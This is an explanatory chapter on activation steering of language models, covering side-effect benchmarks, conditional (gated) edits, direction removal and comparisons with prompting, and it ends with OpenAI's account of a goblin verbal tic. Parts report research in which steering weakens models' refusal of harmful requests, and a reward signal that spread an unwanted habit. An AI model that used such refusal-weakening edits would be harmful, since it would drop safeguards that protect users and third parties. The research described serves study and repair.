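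### Safety-related behaviour

A fix for formatting would not be worth making if it also made an assistant more sycophantic, and the average change over 67 behaviours is little help in finding such side effects. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) looked for them with 18 sets of test questions, using five steering methods on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Some edits were meant to reduce hallucination (false or unsupported statements), some to reduce social bias, and some to test how easily steering could weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests.

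To summarise the side effects, they squared the change on each test that wasn't the target, averaged the squares and took the square root. Squaring prevents gains from cancelling losses. For example, changes of +3, −4 and 0 points give 2.9. The table shows the results in percentage points, averaged over models and methods.

| Area affected | Weaker refusal | Less hallucination | Less bias |
|---|---|---|---|
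| Social behaviour | 12.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Moral judgement | 9.7 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| Honesty and common misconceptions | 6.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Hallucination | 3.2 | target | 2.2 |
| Bias | 2.8 | 2.9 | target |
| Refusal | target | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Reasoning | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

Social behaviour covers sycophancy, favouring particular brands, claiming human traits and trying to prolong the conversation. It was the most vulnerable area, with one score falling by as much as 76%. Of 990 changes, 515 were for the worse, 343 for the better and 132 were zero. The harmful changes tended to be larger and accounted for 84% of the sum of the squared changes.

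As with Commey's prompts, a test on one model is a poor guide to another, because edits with the same aim can have opposite effects. The table leaves out political views because a shift in either direction is hard to call better or worse. Edits against hallucination shifted these views by up to 25% to the right and up to 28% to the left. When the edits targeted answers that contradict the supplied text, Gemma moved left and Llama moved right. Weakening refusal severely damaged Llama's moral judgement but hardly affected Qwen's. Side effects on social behaviour and moral judgement exceeded 10 points in Llama and were around 5 in Gemma and Qwen.

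The side effects of steering also depend on how researchers compute the direction. Two methods each made Llama about 50% more accurate on factual questions that it had to answer from memory. Steering with a difference of means also made Llama contradict a supplied text more often, while steering with the direction along which the activations varied most made it do so less often.

Improving one good behaviour didn't always improve related ones. In Llama, some edits raised moral judgement scores by up to 21%, but two of the methods also made the model more biased and more likely to invent facts.

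Siu and colleagues discarded any edit that noticeably changed the model's predictions on a set of ordinary instructions. The side effects in the table come from edits that passed this check, so an edit can look harmless on everyday requests and still change how a model treats its users. Without the check, the side effects often more than doubled. The researchers hypothesize that the cause may be superposition, the overlap that occurs when a model represents more features than it has dimensions.

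The low figures for reasoning are weak reassurance, because the models had to answer with a single token and no working, so the tests could not show damage to a long chain of steps. In Kang and Kim's experiment, the two attention methods, PASTA and SpotLight, ruined performance on school arithmetic problems, which do require such a chain. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), steering Phi-3 Mini through SAE features made it refuse more safe requests and lowered its scores on factual recall and reasoning. The model never refused a question in those tests, so extra refusals do not explain the lower scores.

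## How can an activation edit be confined to the failing case?

An activation edit that makes the same change during every reply also affects replies that were already fine. Designers can reduce this harm by applying the edit only when the failure is likely, or by choosing a change that has less effect on the model's other behaviour.

### A switch that reads the prompt

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, wanted models to refuse harmful requests and answer the rest. Adding a "refusal" direction made the models refuse almost everything, so they put the edit behind a detector. They call the method conditional activation steering, or CAST, and it has four steps:

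1. Collect contrasting examples. For the behaviour, they joined ordinary instructions to typical openings of a refusal ("Sorry I can't") or of a helpful answer. For the condition, they generated 4,050 harmful prompts and paired each with a harmless one.
2. Run the model on the examples and extract the main direction of difference at each layer. This gives a behaviour vector v, which produces refusals, and a condition vector c, which indicates a harmful prompt.
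3. Search for the layer and threshold at which c best separates the harmful prompts from the harmless ones.
4. Compare each new prompt's activations with c. If they pass the threshold, add v at the chosen layers for every token of the reply.

As a formula, the edit is:

x′ = x + gαv, where g is 1 if the prompt passes the threshold and 0 if it doesn't

x is the activation vector and α is the strength of the push. The check runs only once, while the model reads the prompt, so it adds no computation to later tokens. The search in step 3 takes most of the setup time, and most of the experiments took less than an hour to repeat.

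Lee and colleagues tested seven models on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts that they had not used to build the vectors. The table shows the percentage of prompts each model refused with no edit, with the edit always on, and with the edit behind the gate.

| Model | Harmful: no edit | Always on | Gated | Harmless: no edit | Always on | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8 | 100.0 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 2.2 |
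| Danube 3 | 46.2 | 77.1 | 69.8 | 0.6 | 46.0 | 1.8 |
| OLMo | 53.1 | 93.3 | 86.2 | 5.2 | 89.6 | 6.0 |
| Zephyr | 35.8 | 99.3 | 88.2 | 0.2 | 94.8 | 6.8 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 | 98.0 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 91.8 | 2.4 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 3.0 | 80.6 | 3.2 |
| NeuralDaredevil | 25.8 | 99.1 | 83.3 | 2.4 | 98.6 | 3.0 |

Without the gate, the edit raised refusals of harmless prompts by 45 to 96 percentage points, which made it useless as a repair. With the gate, the increase was between 0.2 and 6.6 points. However, the detector missed some harmful prompts, so in six of the seven models the gated edit kept between 76% and 83% of the ungated edit's gain on harmful prompts. Qwen 1.5 32B was the exception, but it already refused most harmful prompts.

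Developers can't copy the settings from one model to another. Useful thresholds for Hermes 2 Pro lay between 0 and 0.1, while Zephyr's detector for harmful prompts worked best between 0.4 and 0.6. Adding more examples stops helping fairly soon, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the method's reliance on distinctions the model already represents.

### What a false alarm costs

Suppose the airline's assistant sometimes quotes fares in the wrong currency. The error can happen on 2% of requests, and an edit that prevents it spoils 10% of the other replies it is applied to. If the edit is always on, then for every 10,000 requests it spoils 980 of the 9,800 replies where the error could not have happened, or 9.8% of all replies.

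The airline could instead apply the edit only when a detector flags a request. If the detector flags 90% of the failing cases and 1% of the others, the edit reaches 180 of the 200 failing cases. It also reaches 98 requests that didn't need it and spoils about 10 of them, or 0.1% of all requests. Compared with editing every request, the airline loses a tenth of the benefit and avoids 99% of the damage.

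The general formula for the damage is:

share of requests spoiled = (1 − p) × a × s

Here p is the share of requests where the failure can occur, a is the false-alarm rate, and s is the share of unnecessarily edited replies that the edit spoils. When failures are rare, (1 − p) is close to one, so the damage depends almost entirely on a and s. Even with this good detector, 98 of 278 detections are false alarms.

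The example assumes that the edit harms falsely flagged requests no more than others. That may be optimistic, since a detector tends to fire by mistake on requests that resemble the failing ones. If the edit spoiled half of the replies to those 98 falsely flagged requests, the damage would rise from 0.1% to 0.5% of requests.

### Harmless requests that resemble the failure

Lee and colleagues drew their harmless test prompts from a general collection of instructions, such as naming two countries that use the euro. A detector can easily tell these from requests for help with a crime. Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) gave CAST a harder test in *PatchBench*. They found harmful prompts that each model answered, and kept the 50 clearest failures per model. For each failure, they had a language model write 19 variants with the same harmful aim and ten similar but harmless prompts. Five of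 the harmless prompts kept the structure of the original request, and five reused its alarming words in an innocent question.

The table shows results before and after adding CAST. The last column gives the change in percentage points on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused (%) | Harmless neighbours answered (%) | Change on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 40.1 → 82.5 | 98.6 → 82.4 | −3.44 |
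| Mistral 7B | 32.2 → 67.5 | 99.2 → 91.4 | −1.16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.2 → 81.5 | 97.1 → 70.8 | −0.07 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2 → 58.5 | 98.8 → 76.8 | −0.52 |

On Llama, general knowledge hardly changed, but the repaired model refused over a quarter of the harmless neighbouring prompts, a side effect that checking only MMLU would have missed. The gate still helped. Without one, the same kind of edit left Llama answering only 47.8% of these prompts and Gemma 28.4%. Llama's mistakes came more from prompts with a similar structure, and Gemma's from prompts with similar words.

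AdaSteer adjusts the strength of the push according to a measure of how harmful the prompt is. On Gemma, it refused 87.6% of the harmful prompts and answered 86.7% of the neighbours, both better results than CAST's. But it lowered the MMLU score by 4 points, perhaps because a graded push is seldom exactly zero. CAST had the smallest loss on MMLU in three of the four models.

For the airline, the equivalent of a harmless neighbour would be a question about exchange rates or a customer's request for the fare in another currency. The damage a gate lets through depends on how many such requests the airline gets, so the airline's tests should include plenty of them.

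### Gates that open during the reply

CAST suits failures that can be predicted from the prompt, but some prompts give no clear signal. A question about baggage might lead to a bulleted list or to two plain sentences, and the model's activations may not show which until it has begun to write. CAST's gate would have to treat every baggage question alike, and once open, it would stay open until the end of the reply.

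The alternative is to decide again at each token. Sieve's edit worked this way, acting only where its regex feature fired. PSR, the method in *Steer Like the LLM*, learns how strongly to push at each token from the activations just before the push:

x′ = x + αg(x)d

Here d is a learned direction, g(x) is a learned strength that varies with the text, and α is a single setting that scales the whole edit. The design is based on the observation that written instructions change the model's activations strongly at some tokens and less at others. One version of PSR acts at a single layer and another at every layer. The every-layer version substantially raised the target behaviour in a benchmark by Yang and colleagues, but it had some side effects.

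PSR's gate, unlike CAST's, learns to imitate where a prompt would act, so it need not be zero on requests that need no repair. If the airline's written ban on lists also made explanations of rebooking less clear, an accurate imitation of the ban would probably do the same.

Later methods refine the gate. *GAPS* (2026) contrasts CAST's on-off switch with a method that scales the push by a probe's output, and adds its own gate for each number in the activation vector. This gate allows an edit only if the number generally helps to distinguish the unwanted concept from the wanted one and its current value looks more like the unwanted concept.

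A gate that reacts to one token at a time can switch on and off from one token to the next. One of the gates in *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) therefore uses a running average over roughly the last five tokens. Averaging should prevent some false alarms, but it also delays the response. Even a few tokens of delay could matter for bulleted lists, because the model may already have written the first bullet. It could still finish the list as sentences, but the result would look odd.

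### Removing a direction

Another kind of edit needs no detector, because it takes away only what is already there. To remove a direction d of length one, the edit subtracts however far the activations extend along it:

x′ = x − (x·d)d

Removing a direction d from an activation x changes nothing where the direction is absent, because x·d is zero. Removal can only erase a behaviour, so it could suppress lists but not make the assistant more polite.

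Removal is less precise than a gate, because x·d can be above zero even when the behaviour is absent. Take the invented vectors from earlier, with "bulleted list" along (0, 0.6, 0.8):

| Reply | Before | x·d | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains a refund with a list | (3, 4, 4) | 5.6 | (3, 0.64, −0.48) |
| Explains a refund without a list | (3, 1, 0) | 0.6 | (3, 0.64, −0.48) |
| Mentions a refund, no explanation | (3, 0, 0) | 0 | (3, 0, 0) |

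The second reply contains no list, but removal still reduces its signal for "step-by-step explanation" from 1 to 0.64 because the two directions overlap. A perfect gate would have left this reply unchanged. Removal doesn't affect the third reply, and it does far less harm here than subtracting the full (0, 3, 4) from every reply.

A variant sets x·d to its average on texts without the behaviour instead of zero. If that average were 0.6, the first reply would become (3, 1, 0), which exactly matches the version without a list, and the second would not change. The third would now change slightly, to (3, 0.36, 0.48).

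Siu and colleagues tested both forms of removal, without a gate, against three methods that add a direction. They scored each method by dividing its success on its target by its side effects. Removal scored between 4.6 and 9.7 at weakening refusal, while none of the additive methods reached 1. This advantage did not extend to other aims. An additive method did best against social bias in Gemma and Qwen, and removal made hallucination worse in Gemma. Removal may work well on refusal because a model either refuses or doesn't, so a single direction can capture most of the difference.

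### Choosing the push that does least damage

Even a perfect gate doesn't prevent side effects in the replies where it applies the edit. A customer whose request would have led to a list still wants a clear explanation, so it matters what else the edit changes. Nguyen and colleagues treat this as an optimisation problem. Their method, COAST, fixes how far along the target direction the activations must end up, then looks for the new vector that meets this requirement with the least collateral damage.

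They define the damage as a weighted average of squared changes along the other features:

damage = (x′ − x)ᵀ Σ (x′ − x)

Here x is the old activation vector, x′ is the new one and Σ is a table of weights. x′ must have the same length as x, and its alignment with the target direction must equal a value that the user sets. The alignment constraint rules out the trivial solution x′ = x.

An invented example, which ignores the length constraint, shows how the weights change the push. The aim is to lower "bulleted list" by 5. "Step-by-step explanation" has a cosine of 0.6 with the list direction. It is common in the airline's replies, so it has a weight of 6.25. "Archaic spelling" is at right angles to the list direction and less common, so it has a weight of 1.

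| | Straight push | Adjusted push |
|---|---|---|
| Change in "bulleted list" | −5 | −5 |
| Change in "step-by-step explanation" | −3 | −0.6 |
| Change in "archaic spelling" | 0 | +3 |
| Weighted damage | 56.25 | 11.25 |

The adjusted edit lowers the target by the same amount but does a fifth of the damage, because it moves activations along a direction the model rarely uses.

Nobody can list all the features in a real model and their weights. A sparse autoencoder could supply an approximate list, but someone would have to train one for every layer, and adding up its features one by one would ignore which of them tend to occur together. COAST instead uses the second moments of ordinary activations, which are the average products of every pair of numbers in the activation vector. It computes these averages over 100,000 tokens from a general collection of web pages. Directions in which ordinary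 text often produces large activations get high weights, and the products of different numbers capture features that occur together.

This choice penalises changes to frequent features more than changes to rare ones. A feature for medical emergencies on board would get little weight because it is rare in ordinary web text, however much it mattered to the airline. Nguyen and colleagues allow for other weights, so the airline could compute them from its own conversations and give extra weight to subjects where a mistake would be serious.

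They compared the methods by how often the steered model showed the target behaviour and by its accuracy on six standard tests. On Gemma 2 9B, adding a direction succeeded 30–40% of the time but reduced the model's performance by 10–20%. Angular Steering, which rotates activations within a fixed plane, preserved performance but succeeded less than 10% of the time. COAST offered a better compromise than either, with up to 20% higher accuracy than adding a direction at the same success rate across the four models tested.

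Most of that improvement doesn't come from the weights. Slerp, an older method, turns the activation vector straight towards the target without changing its length, as COAST would if it weighted every direction equally. Averaged over all strengths on Gemma 2 9B, Slerp succeeded 19.3% of the time with 71.9% accuracy, and COAST 19.5% of the time with 72.2% accuracy. The two methods' average accuracies were within 0.4 points of each other in all four models. COAST scored higher on school arithmetic in every model, by 0.3 to 2.3 points, but that test had only 100 questions.

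Both methods were also mildly gated, because Nguyen and colleagues scaled the required alignment by how strongly each activation already pointed along the target direction. At the strongest setting, an activation with a cosine of 0.5 to the target would move to −0.5, while one with a cosine of 0.02 would move only to −0.02. This may partly explain their advantage over simple addition, which pushed every token equally.

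The damage score could be useful for comparing edits before running a full set of tests. On Qwen 2.5 14B, higher damage scores went with lower accuracy on all six tests, with a correlation stronger than −0.9. But the comparison included each method at many strengths, and increasing a method's strength both raises the damage score and lowers accuracy. The correlation therefore doesn't show that the score can be used to identify the safer of two equally effective edits. COAST slows generation by only 0.9% to 4%.

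### When the gate opens and the damage remains

Siu and colleagues also tried replacing their check, which looked for changed predictions on ordinary instructions, with CAST's gate. For weakening refusal, gated edits were as effective as unchecked edits, and their side effects were close to those of checked edits. For hallucination, gated edits were usually the most effective of the three and added only minor side effects. The gate did worse on bias because the test questions resembled the ordinary instructions used to calibrate it, and it opened too often.

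Gating failed more seriously on Llama 3.1 8B, where an edit meant to reduce answers that contradict the supplied text left the model partly compliant with harmful requests, much more biased and worse at moral judgement. The model is identical to the original when the gate stays shut, so this damage must have come from prompts that opened it. A stricter threshold might have prevented some of the damage but missed more of the hallucinations.

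False alarms add up when one model has several gated edits. If the airline had 20 edits, each with an independent 1% false-alarm rate, about 18% of requests would trigger at least one edit unnecessarily. If each edit spoiled 10% of the replies it was wrongly applied to, about 2% of all replies would be spoiled, compared with 0.1% for a single edit.

Edits can also interfere with one another. Lee and colleagues successfully combined rules that all added refusals, such as for hate speech or legal advice. When they added refusals for some subjects and removed them for others, the added refusals often became less reliable because the conditions could conflict. Canesse and colleagues leave open how to detect such interference when a model has many repairs.

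## Does steering do better than a prompt once side effects are counted?

Ong and colleagues found that steering one behaviour changes 20 or 30 others, but their matrix covers only steering. A team choosing a fix also needs to know whether asking for the same behaviour in the prompt would do less damage. Researchers have debated this since January 2025, mostly through benchmarks, and the answer depends a good deal on what each benchmark measures.

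### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared how well prompting, fine-tuning and steering make a model bring a given concept into its answers to unrelated requests. The researchers took 500 concepts from the published labels of SAE features and tested two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each concept they prepared 144 training examples, half with the concept and half without. The prompt baseline needed no examples, only a short instruction to include the concept, which a language model wrote and the researchers placed before the user's request.

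GPT-4o-mini then gave each reply three scores from 0 to 2: c for how well it included the concept, i for how closely it related to the request, and f for fluency. The overall score is their harmonic mean:

overall = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f), or 0 if any of the three is 0

A reply that scores 2 on every measure gets an overall score of 2, and one that scores 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5. An otherwise perfect answer that never mentions the concept gets 0, as does a fluent reply about the concept that ignores the question. An ordinary average would give both 1.33.

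For methods with a strength setting, the researchers tried 14 strengths per concept, used half of the requests to choose the best one, and scored it on the other half. The table shows the overall scores, averaged over two layers of each model.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.68 | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 |
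| ReFT-r1 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference of means | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| SAE feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |

On the smaller model, the prompt was about level with LoReFT and only slightly ahead of the other forms of training. On the larger model, it was far ahead of every other method, because its score rose by half while the other scores hardly changed.

Wu and colleagues concluded that prompting and fine-tuning beat steering, but this depends partly on how they classified the methods. They counted LoReFT, which trains an edit to the model's activations without changing the weights, as fine-tuning, while later work counts it as steering. Their own method, ReFT-r1, also learns its direction by training the model to produce the wanted replies. The edits that did badly were mostly those whose direction came from averages or from an SAE, without any check on how the direction affected the model's writing.

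Wu and colleagues acknowledge a further weakness in the SAE result. An automatic system wrote the feature labels, and it tended to describe particular words and miss more abstract concepts. Steering with a mislabelled feature will fail however good the feature is. But when Wu and colleagues chose features using their own training examples instead of the labels, the score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

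### Better labels for the features

Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that the labels were the problem. They ran Gemma 2 9B on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They looked for SAE features that were active on posts with a given tag and inactive on the rest. After discarding features that seemed to have little effect on the model's output, they kept the 50 best matches from each site.

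Jørgensen and Hansen also changed the edit by clamping the feature, which means fixing its strength at one high value for every token. Wu and colleagues had instead added a multiple of the feature's direction. Jørgensen and Hansen chose the clamped value separately for each feature, and they present this as another difference from AxBench, although Wu and colleagues also describe choosing a strength for each concept.

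With these changes, SAE steering on several of the sites scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. Some of the improvement came from the new labels, which were simpler, and the prompt baseline also scored higher with them. But the selected features steered better than random ones even under their old labels, so clearer wording does not explain all of the improvement.

Prompting still scored higher than steering. LoRA is also a weak baseline on this model, since it scored about 0.6 in AxBench, compared with 1.07 for the prompt. The gap between steering and prompting mostly closed when only the concept score was counted, which suggests that steering's remaining disadvantage is in relevance and fluency. A successful edit can still spoil an answer. In one published reply, with an "alcohol" feature turned up, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then warned the user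 to drink responsibly. The reply scored 1.5 out of 2.

Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" to the model and consider it less useful in production than in research. They couldn't get it to work well on Llama 3.1 8B. Another attempt with the same model tried to recreate Golden Gate Claude with the Eiffel Tower in place of the bridge. After careful tuning, steering got the tower into many replies, but a direct instruction in the system prompt worked better.

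### SteerScope

AxBench measures only two side effects, lost relevance and lost fluency, and only in replies that were supposed to contain the concept. SteerScope, the test suite that Yang and colleagues released in October 2026, also tests knowledge, mathematics, safety and the other abilities described earlier. Of its 15 metrics, one measures how clearly replies express the concept, eleven measure side effects, and three measure how well a method carries over to other languages and how much it depends on its training examples.

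Yang and colleagues combine the eleven side effects by dividing each loss by the range of its scale and averaging the results. A composite of 0.10 means the scores fell by an average of 10% of their range. Gains on one test can offset losses on another.

They compared 23 methods on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, again with 500 concepts, though the more resource-intensive tests used only 50 and full fine-tuning used only 20. Four of the 23 are baselines: LoRA, full fine-tuning and two kinds of prompt. A language model wrote a separate main prompt for each concept. The simple prompt was one fixed sentence telling the model to include the concept even where it made no sense.

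No activation method made either model express the concept more strongly than the main prompt did without also causing greater composite side effects. A-PSR, the version of PSR that acts at every layer, came closest. On the 9B model, it raised the concept score by 1.30 points over the unsteered model, with composite side effects of 0.12.

This result could have depended on giving all eleven tests equal weight, so Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a million random weightings. In over 99.8% of them, no other method beat the main prompt on both concept expression and side effects. When they concentrated the weight on a few tests, the figure fell to 89% on the 2B model and 92% on the 9B model. The methods also ranked differently from test to test, and some beat the prompt on particular abilities. A team that cares about only one or two abilities might find an edit that suits it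 better than a prompt.

The next table shows three of the scores for some of the methods, on requests in English. Each figure is the change from the unmodified model, in points on the 0-to-2 scale. Higher is better for gains and worse for losses.

| Method | Concept gain, 9B | Relevance loss, 9B | Fluency loss, 9B | Concept gain, 2B | Relevance loss, 2B | Fluency loss, 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
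| Main prompt | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Simple prompt | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| LoRA | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Difference of means | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| SAE feature | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

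A-PSR beats the main prompt on AxBench's overall score, with a gain of 1.18 against 1.03 on the 9B model and 0.95 against 0.84 on the 2B model. The prompt ranks higher on SteerScope only because SteerScope counts more side effects than AxBench does.

On the 9B model, LoRA and full fine-tuning did worse than the main prompt on all three scores. On the 2B model, both expressed the concept more strongly than the prompt, but LoRA lost almost three times as much relevance and full fine-tuning about six times as much. Both methods used only 72 training examples per concept, so these results test only very small training runs.

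The two prompts differ as much as many of the methods do. With the simple prompt, the 9B model expressed the concept about as strongly as with A-PSR, but lost two and a half times as much relevance. Either steering or prompting can therefore do better in a comparison that uses a crude prompt.

Some of the lost relevance also comes from the task itself. The training examples came from a language model told to work in the concept even if the reply was not fully coherent, and the request for the main prompt contained a similar instruction. A model that inserts dinosaurs into tax advice is therefore doing what it was trained or prompted to do. Fixing bulleted lists would not require anything so disruptive, so these results probably overstate how much relevance an airline's model would lose with either method.

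The scores are approximate. GPT-4o-mini judged all three, as in AxBench, where its ratings correlated at 0.58 with human ratings. The human raters agreed with one another no better (0.57), and there were only five of them, each rating 30 replies.

### Other languages and fewer examples

An airline's customers write in many languages, and an edit built from English examples may behave differently in the others. Yang and colleagues ran the same requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The concept usually appeared as strongly as in English, but the side effects grew. On the 9B model, relevance loss rose from 0.19 to 0.51 for LoRA, from 0.38 to 0.67 for the difference of means, and from 0.20 to 0.27 for A-PSR. The main prompt's loss doubled, but only from 0.04 to 0.08.

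Unlike a prompt, A-PSR also needs training data. In a separate test with 24 training examples per concept instead of 144, its overall gain on the 9B model was 0.91, compared with 1.06 for the main prompt. On the 2B model, the gains were 0.63 for A-PSR and 0.79 for the prompt.

Both benchmarks mainly test topics, and prompting may be less dominant elsewhere. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) introduces a method that scored 0.28 to 0.32 points above the best earlier activation method in its comparison on AxBench, though prompting still won. On tests of truthfulness, personality traits and emotion, the new method beat prompting on all three models. A prompt can easily get a model to mention baseball, but telling it to be truthful may achieve little if it doesn't know which of its beliefs are false. Nobody has yet run the new method through SteerScope's side-effect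 tests, so these results show only how well it steers, not what side effects it has.

### From benchmark to deployed fix

These benchmarks mostly test adding a behaviour, using a prompt with one instruction and applying every edit to every request. The airline instead wants to remove a behaviour, its prompt already contains twenty instructions, and it would accept an edit that acted on a tenth of requests.

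At least one study has tested removal directly. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) took directions trained to add a concept and applied them with a negative strength. It compared this with a system prompt that told the model to avoid the concept, using requests rewritten to draw the concept out. The reversed directions did suppress concepts, but the prompt was still the best method overall. This counts against the idea that steering loses only because adding a concept is the wrong task for it. However, the prompt again contained only one instruction.

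AxBench and SteerScope report averages over hundreds of concepts, and these averages are of little use for judging the cases where prompting fails. A team considering an activation edit usually faces one of those cases, because it has already tried a prompt without success. Benchify, for example, turned to Sieve only after a prompt banning regular expressions had failed.

A long system prompt could change the comparison further, because Vasileva's experiments showed that each added instruction tends to make a model a little less reliable at following the others. SteerScope would detect this only in part. One of its eleven side-effect tests, IFEval, measures whether a method makes the model worse at following the checkable instructions in a request, but none of the tests combines the method with a system prompt already full of standing instructions. An activation edit adds no text to the prompt,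 so it might not affect how well the model follows the other nineteen instructions. But it might also interfere with them directly, since most of the activation methods lost more relevance than the main prompt even without other standing instructions.

A-PSR, the best activation method, imitates a written instruction, so it needs one that works, and the airline's ban on lists is failing. The ban might work well alone and fail only alongside the other nineteen instructions. If so, the airline's supplier could train the edit on the ban alone and apply it under the full prompt, though it is unknown whether the edit would still work there.

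### What a gate would change

The case for a conditional edit is easier to put in numbers. Suppose that a prompt and an A-PSR edit would stop the airline's lists equally well, and that they lose as much relevance as on the 9B model, 0.038 and 0.198 points before rounding. Both losses apply to every request. Now put the edit behind a detector that opens for the 10% of requests where a list can come up and, by mistake, for 1% of the rest. The edit acts on 10.9% of requests, and its average loss falls to:

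0.198 × 0.109 ≈ 0.022

This is less than the prompt's 0.038, and the gated edit would stay below that as long as the detector opened the gate for fewer than about 19% of requests.

The calculation favours the edit because the benchmark prompt required the concept in every reply, whereas a ban on lists requires no change to a reply that wouldn't have contained one. So the ban's average loss may be well below 0.038. The airline could also have a program add the prompt line only to requests that the same detector flags. At a loss of 0.038 on 10.9% of requests, the average loss would be about 0.004. A gate is therefore a reason to prefer an activation edit mainly when the failure can be predicted only during the reply, or when the written instruction doesn't work even on the requests that need it.

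In AxBench, activation methods were much better at detecting concepts than at steering. The difference-of-means direction scored a text containing the concept above one without it about 94% of the time, compared with 93% for a language model prompted to look for the concept and 70% for the SAE features. But detection got harder when the concept was rare, as a failure in a deployed model usually is. When Wu and colleagues cut the share of texts with the concept from half to about 1%, the best F1 scores fell from above 0.9 to between 0.73 and 0.79. The F1 score is high only if a detector catches most of the real cases and raises few false alarms.

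No published study appears to compare a conditional edit with a prompt line under a long, full system prompt and count the damage to the other instructions. Sieve comes closest, but it covers only one behaviour at one company. A proper test would take a prompt with one failing instruction out of twenty and try a reworded line, a line added only to flagged requests, an edit that is always on and a conditional edit. It would score the failing instruction and the other nineteen separately.

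### Adjustable strength

Steering's strength is a number that can be adjusted, an advantage the benchmarks do not contradict. Stolfo and colleagues, for example, used this to control the length of a film plot. Yang and colleagues consider it the main reason steering remains useful, since steering can push a concept further than their main prompt did, though with side effects. They also found that some weak pushes slightly improved scores on other tests. On general knowledge, reversing the direction erased these gains or turned them into losses, so the improvement came from the particular concept rather than from small disturbances in general.

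For a repair, the setting allows a team to stop as soon as the fix is good enough. Here is an invented example for the airline, whose assistant wrongly uses a list in 30% of the replies where one can come up:

| Strength | Replies with a forbidden list | Other replies made worse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0% |
| 1 | 18% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 9% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 5% | 4% |

If the airline can tolerate lists in 10% of these replies, it should choose strength 2 and avoid the extra damage at strength 3. SteerScope's results may understate what such tuning can achieve, because Yang and colleagues used the same strength for all concepts at each setting, whereas a team with one behaviour to fix can search for the strength that suits it. The team would have to repeat the search for every new edit, because different features may need different strengths. Jørgensen and Hansen searched separately for each feature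 for this reason.

A prompt can also ask for more or less of something, but nobody can predict how much difference a new wording will make. On the 9B model, switching from SteerScope's main prompt to its simple one raised the concept gain by about a third but made the loss of relevance more than 13 times as large.

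## Can training change one behaviour and leave the rest alone?

Retraining a model adds nothing to its prompt and needs no detector. But the model uses the same weights for every request, so training meant for one situation can change its behaviour in others. OpenAI has published an odd example in which it used both a prompt line and a change in training to counter the same habit.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

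OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that the company's models had mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often since GPT-5.1. The company first checked in November 2025, after users complained that the new model was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in a search for verbal tics. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. These increases did not seem alarming at the time.

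The habit grew again with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that it was concentrated in one of the personalities ChatGPT let users choose. This personality, "Nerdy", had a system prompt that asked for playful language and delight in the world's strangeness. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest.

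The Nerdy prompt was only part of the cause. In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI had a reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, this signal tended to score responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other responses to the same task.

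OpenAI applied this reward only to responses written under the Nerdy prompt. But as mentions of creatures became more common in those responses during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without the prompt. As an example with invented numbers, if mentions doubled from 100 to 200 per 10,000 responses with the prompt, they would also roughly double in responses without it, from 1 to 2 per 10,000.

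Training the model on its own writing probably made this worse. OpenAI fine-tunes its models partly on responses produced during earlier training. Some of the rewarded responses mentioned goblins, so the next round of training used them as examples of good writing, with or without the Nerdy prompt. The model then mentioned goblins more often, and some of those responses could be used in the following round. OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as further tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

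In March 2026 OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned goblins less. OpenAI also removed the reward signal from training and filtered out training examples that contained the creature words. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause. It mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4, although it never had a Nerdy personality. When employees noticed this in Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, the company added a line to the system prompt to suppress these mentions.

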